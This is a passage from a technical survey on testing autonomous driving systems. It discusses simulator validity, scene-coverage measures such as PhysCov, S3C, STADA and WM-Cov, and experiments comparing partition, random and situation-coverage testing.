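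An end-to-end network may have millions of numerical weights, but none specifically represents closeness to cyclists. A small change to one weight could alter the path slightly everywhere or not at all, and the tester could not attribute the result to a decision rule. Testers can therefore apply parameter coverage only to any hand-written parts around the network, such as a controller or a safety monitor. They can still apply a list of responses in full because they observe the responses from outside.

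The tester can also check whether something influenced the decision by changing the scene instead of the system. If the car appears to stop for a pedestrian, the tester can repeat the run without the pedestrian. If the car still stops in the same place, perhaps because it always stops at that crossing, the original run is weak evidence of how it responds to pedestrians. This comparison is the reverse of a metamorphic test because a change that should matter has to make a difference. It requires repeated runs for the same reason parameter coverage does.

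### Whether the simulator is valid for the test

Testers check a simulator by running matched tests in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. Besides fully simulated and fully real tests, they ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which the real car moved but received simulated sensor data, and mixed-reality tests, in which it received real sensor data with simulated objects added.

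On an easy layout, neither system failed in any kind of test. The table shows the number of failed runs on a harder layout in the same room and on a different track in a new room.

| System and track | Real | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
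| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions about the same network. On a track, all five simulated runs failed, while all five runs with the real car succeeded. In a room, all three simulated runs succeeded, while all three real runs failed. No fixed correction to the simulated failure rate, such as doubling it, could fix both errors. The samples are small. If the true failure rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten for the room and less than 1% of the time for the track.

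Lambertenghi and colleagues also traced part of the difference to perception, which was too easy in the simulator. When they gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles on the harder layout, it passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the planning and control software had not caused the earlier real failures. The end-to-end network failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs even though the car's motion was real, so realistic motion did not make up for unrealistic images. These results come from a model car in two rooms, and the gap may be very different for a full-size car with a professional simulator.

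A simulator can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that practitioners share this view. It reports that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, and that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

Evidence that a simulator looks realistic doesn't show that its test results are correct. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Although 94% of the studies reported some validation or measurement, only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as measures of sensor data and of driving behaviour. Even these 61 don't establish which differences change a test's result.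 A simulated image can differ from a photograph in thousands of pixels without affecting the driving, while a small error in the brightness of a lane marking might send the car off the road.

Simulated events can also be unrealistic, even when the simulator renders them well. Mousavi (2025) proposes comparing generated critical scenarios with real crashes and near-crashes by the distribution of their attributes and the distance between them. However, a low similarity score could mean that an event is unrealistic or only that it is new.

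A simulated test covers a situation only if the simulator reproduces it faithfully. Suppose a suite has 1,000 test frames, 200 of which include a low sun, and the simulator darkens shadows correctly but does not reproduce glare in the camera. For a system that drives by camera, running all 1,000 frames covers at most 800 of them. The other 200 need a better simulator, real camera data or a test track.

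## Measuring coverage from sensor data, scenes and simulated runs

A tester who writes test frames fixes the coverage domain before the car is driven. Tag-based coverage also requires someone to define the domain in advance, by choosing the tags. Other measures start from recordings of what the vehicle sensed or did. A program simplifies each recording by a fixed rule, called an abstraction, and counts the distinct results, so recordings that simplify to the same result count as one item.

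This is an advantage on an open road, because a mattress in the lane changes the sensor readings even if nobody thought to list it. But someone still has to choose the abstraction, which replaces the earlier categories and choices. This approach also still relies on the uniformity hypothesis, since it lets one recording represent every other recording that simplifies to the same result.

PhysCov (2023) and S3C (2024) are coverage measures from the University of Virginia. PhysCov simplifies the space around the car, and S3C reduces a scene to a graph of objects.

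### PhysCov and the space a car can reach

A distance sensor such as a lidar measures how far away the nearest surface is in many directions at once. The raw readings almost never repeat exactly, so counting different readings would make every moment a new item. Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, reduce the readings in three steps:

1. Take the readings at one moment, which outline the open space around the car.
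2. Use the car's speed and dynamics to work out the region it can physically reach, and discard whatever lies outside.
3. Approximate the remaining shape with a short vector, which is a list of a few numbers. Moments with the same vector are the same item.

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian crossing. A van has stopped 11 metres ahead at the right-hand edge of the lane, and a cyclist 12 metres ahead is passing it. In a simple version of PhysCov, the reachable region might be everything within two seconds' travel, or 20 metres at this speed. The tester measures the open distance in five directions (20° left, 10° left, straight ahead, 10° right and 20° right) and rounds each one down to a multiple of 5 metres. The cyclist blocks the path straight ahead and the van blocks the path 10° to the right, so the vector is (20, 20, 10, 10, 20). The crossing doesn't affect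 the vector because painted markings don't obstruct any of the measured distances.

Each of the five numbers can be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, which gives a coverage domain of 5^5 = 3,125 vectors. Some of these vectors probably never occur, just as some of FIND's frames are impossible.

Discarding objects beyond the car's reach has a physical justification that a list of tags lacks, because a wall 60 metres away does not yet matter to a car that can cover only 20. But the region depends only on the ego vehicle's motion. At 5 m/s, the region in this example ends 10 metres ahead, the distance the vehicle covers in two seconds. It therefore leaves out a car 45 metres away that is approaching at 20 m/s, although that car will travel 40 metres in the same time. The vector also does not record what the objects are, so replacing the cyclist with a wheelie bin of the same width would give the same five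 numbers.

Using more directions or smaller steps describes the space more precisely but takes more computing. Hildebrandt and colleagues tried PhysCov on two vehicles in two simulators and reported a high positive correlation between it and the number of crashes the tests found.

### S3C and graphs of objects

Spatial semantic scene coverage (S3C) keeps the type of each object, which PhysCov drops. It turns each moment into a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations between them, such as "ahead of". Moments with identical graphs count as one item. Swapping two cars leaves the graph unchanged, but swapping a car and a lorry can change it.

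For the street scene, the graph might have five nodes: the ego vehicle, the van, the bicycle, the lane and the crossing. Its edges record that the van and the bicycle are both near the ego vehicle and ahead of it, that the van is to the right of the bicycle, and that everything is in the same lane, but not the exact distances. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of this kind and counts an object as "near" if it is more than 10 and at most 16 metres away. The cyclist could therefore be anywhere in a six-metre stretch without changing the graph.

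There is no fixed number of possible graphs, unlike the 3,125 vectors, because a scene can contain any number of road users. Saha and colleagues explain that S3C takes its coverage domain from specifications that apply to individual scenes. If a specification concerns cyclists at crossings, the tester counts only the distinctions relevant to it. The tester can then describe an uncovered item in words, such as "no scene with a cyclist beside a stopped van", which isn't possible for a missing PhysCov vector.

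Building the graphs is easy in a simulator, which already records where everything is. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, provides a tool that builds them for the CARLA simulator and lets users adjust how precise the relations are. On a real road, a learned detector has to build the graph from camera images, and its mistakes create false items. If the detector gets each road user right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only 77% of scenes with five road users. The other 23% would count towards the wrong item.

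In its original study, which used camera-based vehicles in simulation, S3C distinguished classes of failure-causing inputs better than existing techniques did. Its developers also applied it to open data sets and found both potential and shortcomings.

### Rules that extend over time

A scene graph describes one moment, so it can't show whether the ego vehicle overtook a cyclist or stayed behind. STADA takes its coverage items from written driving rules that describe behavior over time. One rule, derived from Virginia law, has the precondition that the ego vehicle is a safe distance behind a bicycle and the bicycle is later behind the ego vehicle. If this is met, the ego vehicle must have kept a safe distance throughout. STADA works out every distinct way of satisfying the precondition, up to a number of road users set by the tester. Each way is called a configuration, and the configurations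 make up the coverage domain.

Suppose a rule applies when a van or a cyclist is ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane and the ego vehicle later reaches the crossing. STADA splits an "or" into three mutually exclusive cases, so this rule has three items: only a van, only a cyclist, or both. The street scene belongs to "both" if the ego vehicle later reaches the crossing.

The table shows what happens to the item when one thing in the scene changes. The PhysCov and S3C columns refer to the moment described above and are based on the simple versions used here.

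| Change to the scene | PhysCov | S3C | Rule about the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist is 14 metres ahead instead of 12 | same | same | same |
| Cyclist is 9 metres ahead | new | new | same |
| A wheelie bin replaces the cyclist | same | new | new (only a van) |
| The van drives away | new | new | new (only a cyclist) |
| A pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead | same | new | same |
| Ego vehicle is driving at 5 m/s | new | same | same |
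| Ego vehicle turns off before the crossing | same | same | no item |
| Cyclist has stopped instead of riding at 5 m/s | same | same | same |

At 5 m/s, both the van and the cyclist are outside the reachable region, so the vector is (10, 10, 10, 10, 10), the same as for an empty street.

None of the three measures reflects the change in the last row. Assuming the ego vehicle reacts at once and stays in its lane, it has to brake at about 1 m/s² to avoid hitting a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, and at about 4.2 m/s² if the cyclist has stopped. A tester who has run only the easier version, with the moving cyclist, would see all three items marked as covered.

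Saha and colleagues tested STADA in CARLA with two learned driving agents, using eight rules and a relaxed version of one of them. Each agent drove in 80 simulations, on one town map at noon in clear weather. STADA's tests covered 12 of 15 feasible configurations with each agent, while placing ten times as many vehicles at random covered 5. STADA passed that number after 10 to 12 simulations. On a coarser criterion, which counts a rule as covered if its precondition arose at least once, STADA covered 7 of the 9 rules and random placement covered 4.

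The 15 configurations come from a list of 21, from which Saha and colleagues removed six they judged physically impossible. Three of the six came from the rule about following too closely. Its starting condition is that the ego vehicle is in the same lane as the other vehicle, behind it and not yet too close. This condition can be false in seven ways, but they judged only four of them possible. The other three impossible configurations came from a similar rule for emergency vehicles. Keeping all six would have reduced coverage from 80% to 57%.

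A small change in a rule's wording can also make an item reachable. One rule required two vehicles to be away from an intersection in one frame and both at it in the next, which none of the methods produced at 20 frames a second. When Saha and colleagues changed "next" to "eventually", STADA covered the configuration with both agents, and the quickest cases took 0.15 and 0.40 seconds.

Another configuration stayed empty because it required the ego vehicle to overtake in the opposing lane, and both agents stayed behind instead. STADA had given them routes through that lane, so more tests of the same kind would probably not have helped. When items depend on what the ego vehicle does, the tester should record those that no test attempted separately from those that a test attempted but the system did not enter. A filled item shows that the precondition arose, but an oracle still has to check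 whether the car followed the rule.

In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (2022), Schallau and Naujokat also use conditions that extend over time, but arrange them in a tree. Some branches, such as types of road, exclude one another, and others are optional features that may occur together. Every valid selection of branches is a scenario class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number the tree allows. Each independent optional feature doubles the total, so ten of them give 1,024 classes for every road type. A list of hundreds of missing classes is hard to read, so Schallau and Naujokat also list the pairs of features that never occurred together.

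A feature's name can suggest more than its definition contains. The example feature "Pedestrian Crossed" is true if a pedestrian is at any moment in the ego vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. This definition includes a pedestrian standing still in the lane within that distance but excludes one who crosses 11 metres ahead.

### Patterns within a scene, and learned similarity

Because S3C compares whole graphs, one extra car nearby can turn a familiar situation into a new item. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead searches for small patterns inside the graph. Its 18 hand-defined patterns have two to five road users each and include one vehicle following another and a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. Each pattern is an item. The three simplest patterns, with two road users, count only if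 the pair is isolated, while larger patterns count whatever else is in the scene. Searching for a pattern inside a graph can take extremely long in general, but traffic scenes are small enough to make it practical.

Before matching, the program decides which road users to connect. It connects a vehicle to the one it follows if they are within 100 metres of each other, and connects vehicles travelling the same way in different lanes if they are within 50 metres. For oncoming traffic, the limit is 100 metres ahead and 10 metres behind. It leaves out a connection if a short chain of other connections already links the two, so in a row of three cars the last has no direct connection to the first. The graph does not include weather or light.

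Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 scenes of recorded traffic from six American cities with 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA. Each scene lasts 11 seconds.

| Pattern | Recorded traffic | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The 0.3% is about six scenes. If one example were enough to cover a pattern, both data sets would have covered the cut-out, and the difference between them would not have shown. Comparing frequencies is therefore more useful here than a coverage percentage. Mühlenstädt and Bause also look for gaps inside a pattern by marking speed ranges that are reasonably common in the recordings but less than 15% as common in CARLA. In one pattern, the simulated vehicles in the neighbouring lane rarely drove at 12 to 15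 m/s.

Node coverage was 62% overall. Nodes are road users, so presumably 38% of them belonged to none of the 18 patterns. The experiment compared two collections of traffic and did not test a driving system, so it gives no evidence about whether filling the gaps would reveal failures.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also tried training a neural network to learn the abstraction. The network turns each graph into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together. To train it, they made two altered copies of every graph by slightly changing the speeds and distances and removing each connection with a probability of 10%. The network learned to place the two copies near each other and away from other scenes.

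People still chose the abstraction, because they chose which alterations the network should ignore. In some copies, the missing connection would have been the one between a car and the nearest oncoming vehicle, which may be the most important part of the scene for a test of left turns.

Embeddings form a continuous space, so the tester has to decide where one coverage item ends and another begins. Mühlenstädt and Bause suggest finding the regions where recorded scenes are dense and checking whether simulated scenes also fall in them. The recordings then define the coverage domain, which excludes situations that were rare or absent in them. Their paper presents plots of the embeddings and pairs of neighbouring scenes, but no coverage percentage.

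A feature map is a simpler way to place tests in a space. The tester picks a few measurable features, such as the number of bends in a road and how much the car steers, and divides each into ranges to make a grid, in which each cell is an item. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) used such maps to compare programs that generate roads for testing lane keeping. One program, CRAG, filled the largest share of the map for both driving agents in the competition. Features such as steering depend on the agent, so the same roads can fill different cells when a different agent drives on them.

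### Labels from a learned model

A person or program has to decide which item each recording belongs to, which is expensive at the scale of a vehicle fleet. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to do the labelling. Its items are 68 types of conflict between vehicles, such as one turning across another's path. Traffic researchers chose these types for SHRP2, a large study of human driving, so a kind of conflict that human drivers rarely cause may have no label. The labels record only which conflicts occurred in a scene and leave out everything else about it.

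Yildiz and colleagues trained the model in stages on 90,000 scenes from an operational fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long:

1. A largely automated tool, which experts had designed, labelled 10,000 scenes.
2. A large model that processes images and text learned from 8,000 of these and then labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
3. SCOUT, a much smaller model, learned to reproduce the large model's labels. It works from features that the car's perception software has already computed, so it does not have to process the camera images again.

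Labeling a scene takes a person 10 to 15 minutes, the large model 69.4 seconds and SCOUT 7.3 seconds. Labeling 80,000 scenes would take a person at least 13,000 hours. On a single machine, it would take the large model about 64 days and SCOUT about a week.

The large model's F1 score was 0.84 on 2,000 held-out test scenes, and SCOUT's was 0.80. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels the model found, and 1 is perfect. Yildiz and colleagues treat the automated tool's labels as if people had made them, so these scores largely measure agreement between programs.

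Two other figures are hard to reconcile. The large model got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of scenes, but it got only 84.5% of individual labels right. If both figures are simple averages over the same labels, the scenes with any mistake had, on average, about two thirds of their labels wrong.

Averages also give little information about rare conflicts, which a coverage report most needs to get right. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and the model finds every case but wrongly flags one scene in 1,000. In 100,000 scenes it would flag about 110, only 10 of them real. If the target were 50 scenes, the item would wrongly appear covered. A person can check 110 scenes in less than four working days, so it makes sense to have the model find candidates for rare items and people confirm them.

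SCOUT's input also depends on the car's own perception software. If that software missed a cyclist, the features may contain too little for SCOUT to label the conflict, and the coverage count would leave out a scene in which the car made a dangerous mistake. The large model works from camera frames instead, so running it on a random sample of scenes would show how often this happens.

Nuro, the self-driving company that supplied the scenes, also generates new ones. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that a program produced from a written description to fill a coverage gap. The tester has to check that such a scene contains what was described before counting the gap as filled.

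### Coverage in generated worlds

A world model here is a neural network that generates how a driving scene continues, including what the cameras would record, in response to what the ego vehicle does. A tester can ask for a rainy night with a pedestrian crossing and get a dry afternoon with only cars. The vehicle may also make an emergency stop because of a broken edge in the generated map. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the items the tester requested, those realised in a run, and those supported by at least one valid run. A run is invalid if it is implausible or if its outcome comes from an artefact (an error in the generator or simulator). Repeats of the same failure count once.

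If R is the set of requested items, A the set of items that actually occurred and V the set with valid evidence, the three scores are

requested-to-realised coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

realised-to-valid coverage = |V| / |A|

valid coverage = |V ∩ R| / |R|

The vertical bars give the number of items in a set, and ∩ means the items in both sets. Suppose a tester requests 10 items. Eight of them occur, along with four that nobody requested. Six of the eight have valid evidence, but none of the extra four do. The scores are 8/10 = 80%, 6/12 = 50% and 6/10 = 60%. Multiplying the first two gives 40%, not 60%, because the extra items are in the denominator of the second score but not the third. A tester therefore can't calculate valid coverage from the other two scores.

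An item in WM-Cov can be, for example, a type of interaction, a level of risk, a behaviour, a failure mode, or a pair of these. The tester chooses the categories and how to weight single items and pairs in a combined score. This makes WM-Cov closer to a list of tags than to PhysCov, but it also tracks the steps between requesting an item and counting it.

Cui and colleagues ran 360 attempts with two planners, UniAD and VAD, in DriveArena, a platform whose camera images come from a world model. They used six descriptions, such as "rainy dusk", and two run lengths. 304 attempts produced complete runs and 56 produced partial ones.

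| Planner | Complete runs at 5 seconds | Complete runs at 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Lengthening the runs by 2.5 seconds reduced the share that were complete from 97% to 72%. UniAD completed a much smaller share of the longer runs than VAD, but 15 of its 32 partial runs came from one combination of settings in which the planner never responded. Without those 15 runs, UniAD completed 77% of its longer runs and VAD 80%. Cui and colleagues do not present the result as a comparison of the planners' safety or a test of visual realism, so a complete run under "rainy dusk" is not yet evidence that the images looked like rain at dusk.

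Bad evidence can raise a coverage score, as a separate experiment shows. Cui and colleagues took 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator and labelled 690 of them as artefacts. They then selected 100 events in several ways.

| What the selection favours | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
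| WM-Cov's combination | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting events for coverage alone would have filled more than half of the selection with artefacts. The combination scored about 6% lower on coverage and selected no artefacts. But its formula penalises events with a high artefact risk, and events already labelled as artefacts are assigned a high risk, so the zero in the last row largely follows from how the selection works. The experiment does show that excluding those events reduced coverage only slightly.

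The counts of artefacts and distinct failures depend on the labels. In a check of 141 events, two sets of labels agreed exactly on only 41%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most of the disagreement was over whether a failure was a duplicate, and the check confirmed the artefact labels. For this collection of events, the count of artefacts is therefore fairly reliable, and much more so than the count of distinct failures.

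Cui and colleagues also propose a rule that ends testing when recent runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of valid failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are below a set limit, and no required item is missing. In one collection of runs, constructed to resemble a world model's output, a simpler version of the rule stopped testing after 66 runs. Selecting for coverage alone took 109 runs and reached higher final coverage, but included invalid evidence.

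### How fine the abstraction should be

In the street scene, the measures did not distinguish a moving cyclist from a stopped one. Adding speed to the graph would fix this but would also multiply the number of items. The next table counts the possible graphs for scenes with exactly five other road users, if the graph records only how each one relates to the ego vehicle.

| What the graph records about each road user | Possibilities per road user | Possible graphs |
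|---|---|---|
| Ahead or behind, near or far | 4 | 56 |
| One of 3 types, 4 sides and 2 distance bands | 24 | 98,280 |
| One of 3 types, 4 sides and 4 distance bands | 48 | 2,598,960 |
| The same, with 4 speed bands | 192 | about 2.3 billion |

At one scene a second, 1,000 hours of driving gives 3.6 million scenes. These could easily cover all 56 graphs in the first row, and the tester would then learn nothing more from the score, even if no scene had included a cyclist. They could cover at most 0.16% of the graphs in the last row, even if every scene produced a different graph. Small differences, such as a car three lanes away speeding up slightly, would keep producing new graphs, so the score would rise with almost any extra driving.

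With embeddings and feature maps, the tester makes the same choice by setting a distance or a cell size. With PhysCov, the tester sets the number of directions and the size of the steps. The right setting depends on the purpose of the test. A test of emergency braking needs fine steps in distance and closing speed straight ahead, and can probably ignore a parked car behind. A test of lane changes needs less detail straight ahead and more to the sides and rear.

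Test results can show where an abstraction is too coarse. If the same item contains both passes and failures, either the system behaves inconsistently or the abstraction has merged situations that differ in an important way. The tester can repeat one of the failing runs as exactly as the simulator allows. If it keeps failing while others in the same item keep passing, the cause is something the abstraction discards. For the cyclist, that would be the closing speed, and the tester could split the item by closing speed without changing the description of parked cars. The check works only if the tester runs several different tests per item, and a coverage score that counts an item as covered after one test gives testers no reason to do so.

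If an abstraction is too fine, near-duplicates are counted as separate coverage items. He, Chen and colleagues measure this kind of redundancy in driving data in *A Graph-Based Metric on Dataset Diversity and Redundancy Evaluation*. They use vision-language models to list each frame's attributes, connect frames to their attributes in a graph, and calculate five indicators, including attribute overlap. A tester could apply the same idea to coverage items. If many items share nearly all their attributes and the car drives almost identically in them, merging them loses little. But a rare failure may depend on an attribute that the merge removes, so the tester should keep the original recordings so they can be recounted with a different abstraction.

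## Checking whether a coverage score predicts faults

A higher coverage score may not mean that the tests find more faults, even if a tester has split and merged the coverage items until the list looks sensible. Researchers have checked this by experiment since the 1980s, starting with ordinary programs, and the early results surprised people who divided inputs into classes.

### Partition testing against random testing

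Partition testing divides the inputs into classes and takes at least one test from each, as category partitioning does. Random testing draws the same number of tests from all the inputs and ignores the classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared the two by the probability that at least one test fails. If a share θ of all inputs fail, then n random tests find a failure with probability

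P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

If there are k classes, and class i has failure rate θ_i and receives n_i of the n tests, the probability is

P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ_1)^(n_1) × (1 − θ_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − θ_k)^(n_k)

Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs, 8 of which fail, and a tester has time for two tests. Two inputs chosen at random with replacement find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.92² = 0.154. If the tester instead divides the inputs into two classes and tests one random input from each, the probability depends on how the inputs are divided.

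| Sizes of the two classes | Where the 8 failing inputs are | Probability of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 92 | All in the class of 8 | 1 |
| 50 and 50 | All in one class | 0.160 |
| 50 and 50 | Four in each class | 0.154 |
| 1 and 99 | All in the class of 99 | 0.081 |

The tests in all four rows cover 100% of the classes. In the last row, one of the two tests uses an input that works, and the other has an 8 in 99 chance of failing, so the tester would have done better to ignore the classes.

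In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) worked out the conditions that affect how well partition testing detects faults. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain in *Proportional sampling strategy* that most of these conditions involve failure rates that a tester rarely knows before testing. One condition does not involve failure rates. If all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests, as in the two middle rows, partition testing is never worse than random testing.

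Chen and colleagues extend this to classes of different sizes, provided that each class receives tests in proportion to its size. With four tests and classes of 25 and 75 inputs, the small class gets one test and the large one gets three. Four random tests find a failure with probability 0.284. The proportional suite finds one with probability 0.320 if all 8 failing inputs are in the small class and 0.287 if they are all in the large one. Two tests in each class would raise the 0.320 to 0.538 but lower the 0.287 to 0.202.

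Proportional sampling is safe, but it gains little and works poorly for rare hazards. If a class of encounters makes up one in 10,000 of those a car will meet, it gets one in 10,000 tests. A tester who gives it more is assuming that failures are concentrated there. That assumption is often reasonable, but dividing encounters into classes does not by itself justify it.

### When classes help

Hamlet and Taylor also simulated programs with many classes, building on a 1984 study by Duran and Ntafos. In that study's model, each class fails either almost always or very rarely, which should favour partition testing. Partition testing was more effective, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in every variation Hamlet and Taylor tried. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over 25 classes.

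Partition testing's advantage over random testing grew when random inputs seldom reached the classes with high failure rates. At one setting, partition testing had a 0.71 probability of finding a failure and random testing had 0.48, compared with 0.68 and 0.58 when failure rates and class sizes were unrelated. In another simulation, Hamlet and Taylor used one common class and 24 "hidden" classes that random inputs almost never reached. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was better, because most of the partition tests went to hidden classes that had no failures.

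This second simulation is the closer match for driving, where the argument for coverage depends on rare situations. Its results support testing rare situations only if a fair number of them cause trouble. How uniformly the inputs in a class behaved mattered less, since making the failing classes much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as a routine that has a history of failures or was changed late in the project. A tester of a driving system could likewise add tests for conditions that were scarce in the training data, or for manoeuvres that safety drivers have had to interrupt.

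The formulas assume that classes do not overlap, which is true of test frames but not of tags. A scenario tagged "rain" and "night" counts towards both tags, and Hamlet and Taylor say that each overlapping method needs its own analysis to determine whether the overlap helps. The formulas also count all failures equally, whether a scraped kerb or a collision with a cyclist.

### Situation coverage

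Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring the share of the situations a robot or self-driving vehicle could encounter that have been tested. The full set is practically infinite, so the tester replaces it with a short list. In their example, roads can leave a junction in four compass directions, and each junction has at least one road, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 possible shapes. If the vehicle must meet a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to test. If it only has to meet each shape once and each road user once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover.

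A tester can tick these boxes before or after a run. Before it, the tester can check only that the map contains a crossroads and a lorry. Afterwards, the tester can check whether the vehicle met the lorry at the crossroads. That meeting is harder to arrange but is stronger evidence.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that tests could cover all 60 boxes and still miss a fault. In their example, a vehicle turns at the same time as a lorry without allowing for the lorry's length and turning circle. The danger might arise only when the lorry comes from the north and the vehicle from the east, at particular speeds, and the boxes record neither direction nor speed. They argue that a criterion needs a theory of why its boxes group situations sensibly, and they call for experiments with seeded faults, which researchers deliberately add to a system to see whether tests find them.

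Hawkins and Alexander (2019) ran such an experiment in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. A simulated car had to find a target in a small road network while avoiding parked cars, moving cars, the edge of the road and the opposite lane. Three distances defined a situation: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance had six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

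The guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that filled an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. The researchers ran each map once with each of seven seeded faults, such as halving the range at which the car could detect road markings. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

| Average result | Guided by situation coverage | Random |
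|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage more than doubled, but faults revealed per map rose by only 12%. The random method ran more maps in the same time, so it detected faults more often in total, about 980 times compared with about 860.

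Most of the guided method's advantage per map came from two faults that affected overtaking. Guided maps revealed each of these 16 percentage points more often, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. One of the three distances required some long journeys, and the car is more likely to overtake on a long journey. Coverage therefore helped most where one of its categories happened to be related to the cause of a fault, as Hamlet and Taylor's analysis would predict.

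In further experiments, Hawkins and Alexander varied the number of maps so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, and compared coverage with the percentage of runs that found a fault. The r² was 0.17, so differences in coverage accounted for about 17% of the variation in that percentage.

### Why the faults were too easy

Hawkins and Alexander suggest that their choice of faults hid the difference between the methods. They seeded 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car already made many mistakes of its own. About a third of runs included an accident even with no fault seeded. If the code for a seeded fault ran and the car then had an unrelated accident, they counted the fault as found.

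This could have greatly inflated the results. Seven seeded faults whose code always ran but never affected the driving would still have counted as about 7 × 1/3 = 2.3 faults found per map. Because random maps revealed an average fault about 64% of the time, a suite of 218 maps was practically certain to find it, which left the guided method no room to do better.

The researchers expect situation coverage to be more useful for a mature system, where the remaining faults are harder to find. This conjecture is plausible, but a follow-up with a more realistic simulator did not support it. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) used CARLA to test a car that met one other vehicle at a T-junction. The vehicles could take 12 combinations of routes, and eight environmental conditions, such as fog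 and road friction, had six levels each. That makes about 20 million possible situations, so the guided method was designed only to use the levels of each condition equally often.

A neural network detected the other vehicle in the camera image, and a set of rules determined when the car braked. The three seeded faults changed these rules. The first made the car brake only if the network detected a vehicle with at least 95% confidence. The second made it brake only for a vehicle in the exact centre of the image, and the third only for one that was extremely close. The table shows the number of crashes in 100 runs.

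| Version of the car | Random | Guided by situation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No seeded fault | 30 | 30 |
| Must be 95% sure | 69 | 58 |
| Must be in the exact centre | 54 | 51 |
| Must be extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Tahir and Alexander subtract the 30 crashes that happened without a seeded fault, which leaves 39, 24 and 10 crashes from the three seeded faults with random tests, and 28, 21 and 7 with guided tests. If both methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the first fault's would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the other two differences are smaller. Both methods exposed all three faults, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either for finding them. The car was again far from mature, crashing in 30% of runs with no seeded fault, so the conjecture about mature systems remains open. Some of those crashes were unavoidable because the other vehicle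 suddenly turned into the car.

Tahir and Alexander still prefer the guided method because it spreads tests more evenly, which makes the failure rate for each situation more reliable. This is an advantage over a random suite that happens to test one junction layout only once. But 100 runs over 12 combinations of routes leave about eight runs for each. If four of the eight crash, the true failure rate could be from about 16% to 84%.

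York researchers have continued to develop the approach. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) uses it to generate varied tests for a drone that flies in a mine, and adds software that monitors each run for safety violations.

### The number of tests as a hidden cause

Comparing coverage with faults can easily mislead if the test suites differ in size. Adding a test can raise coverage and also reveal another failure, so the two numbers tend to rise together even if coverage is unrelated to where the faults are.

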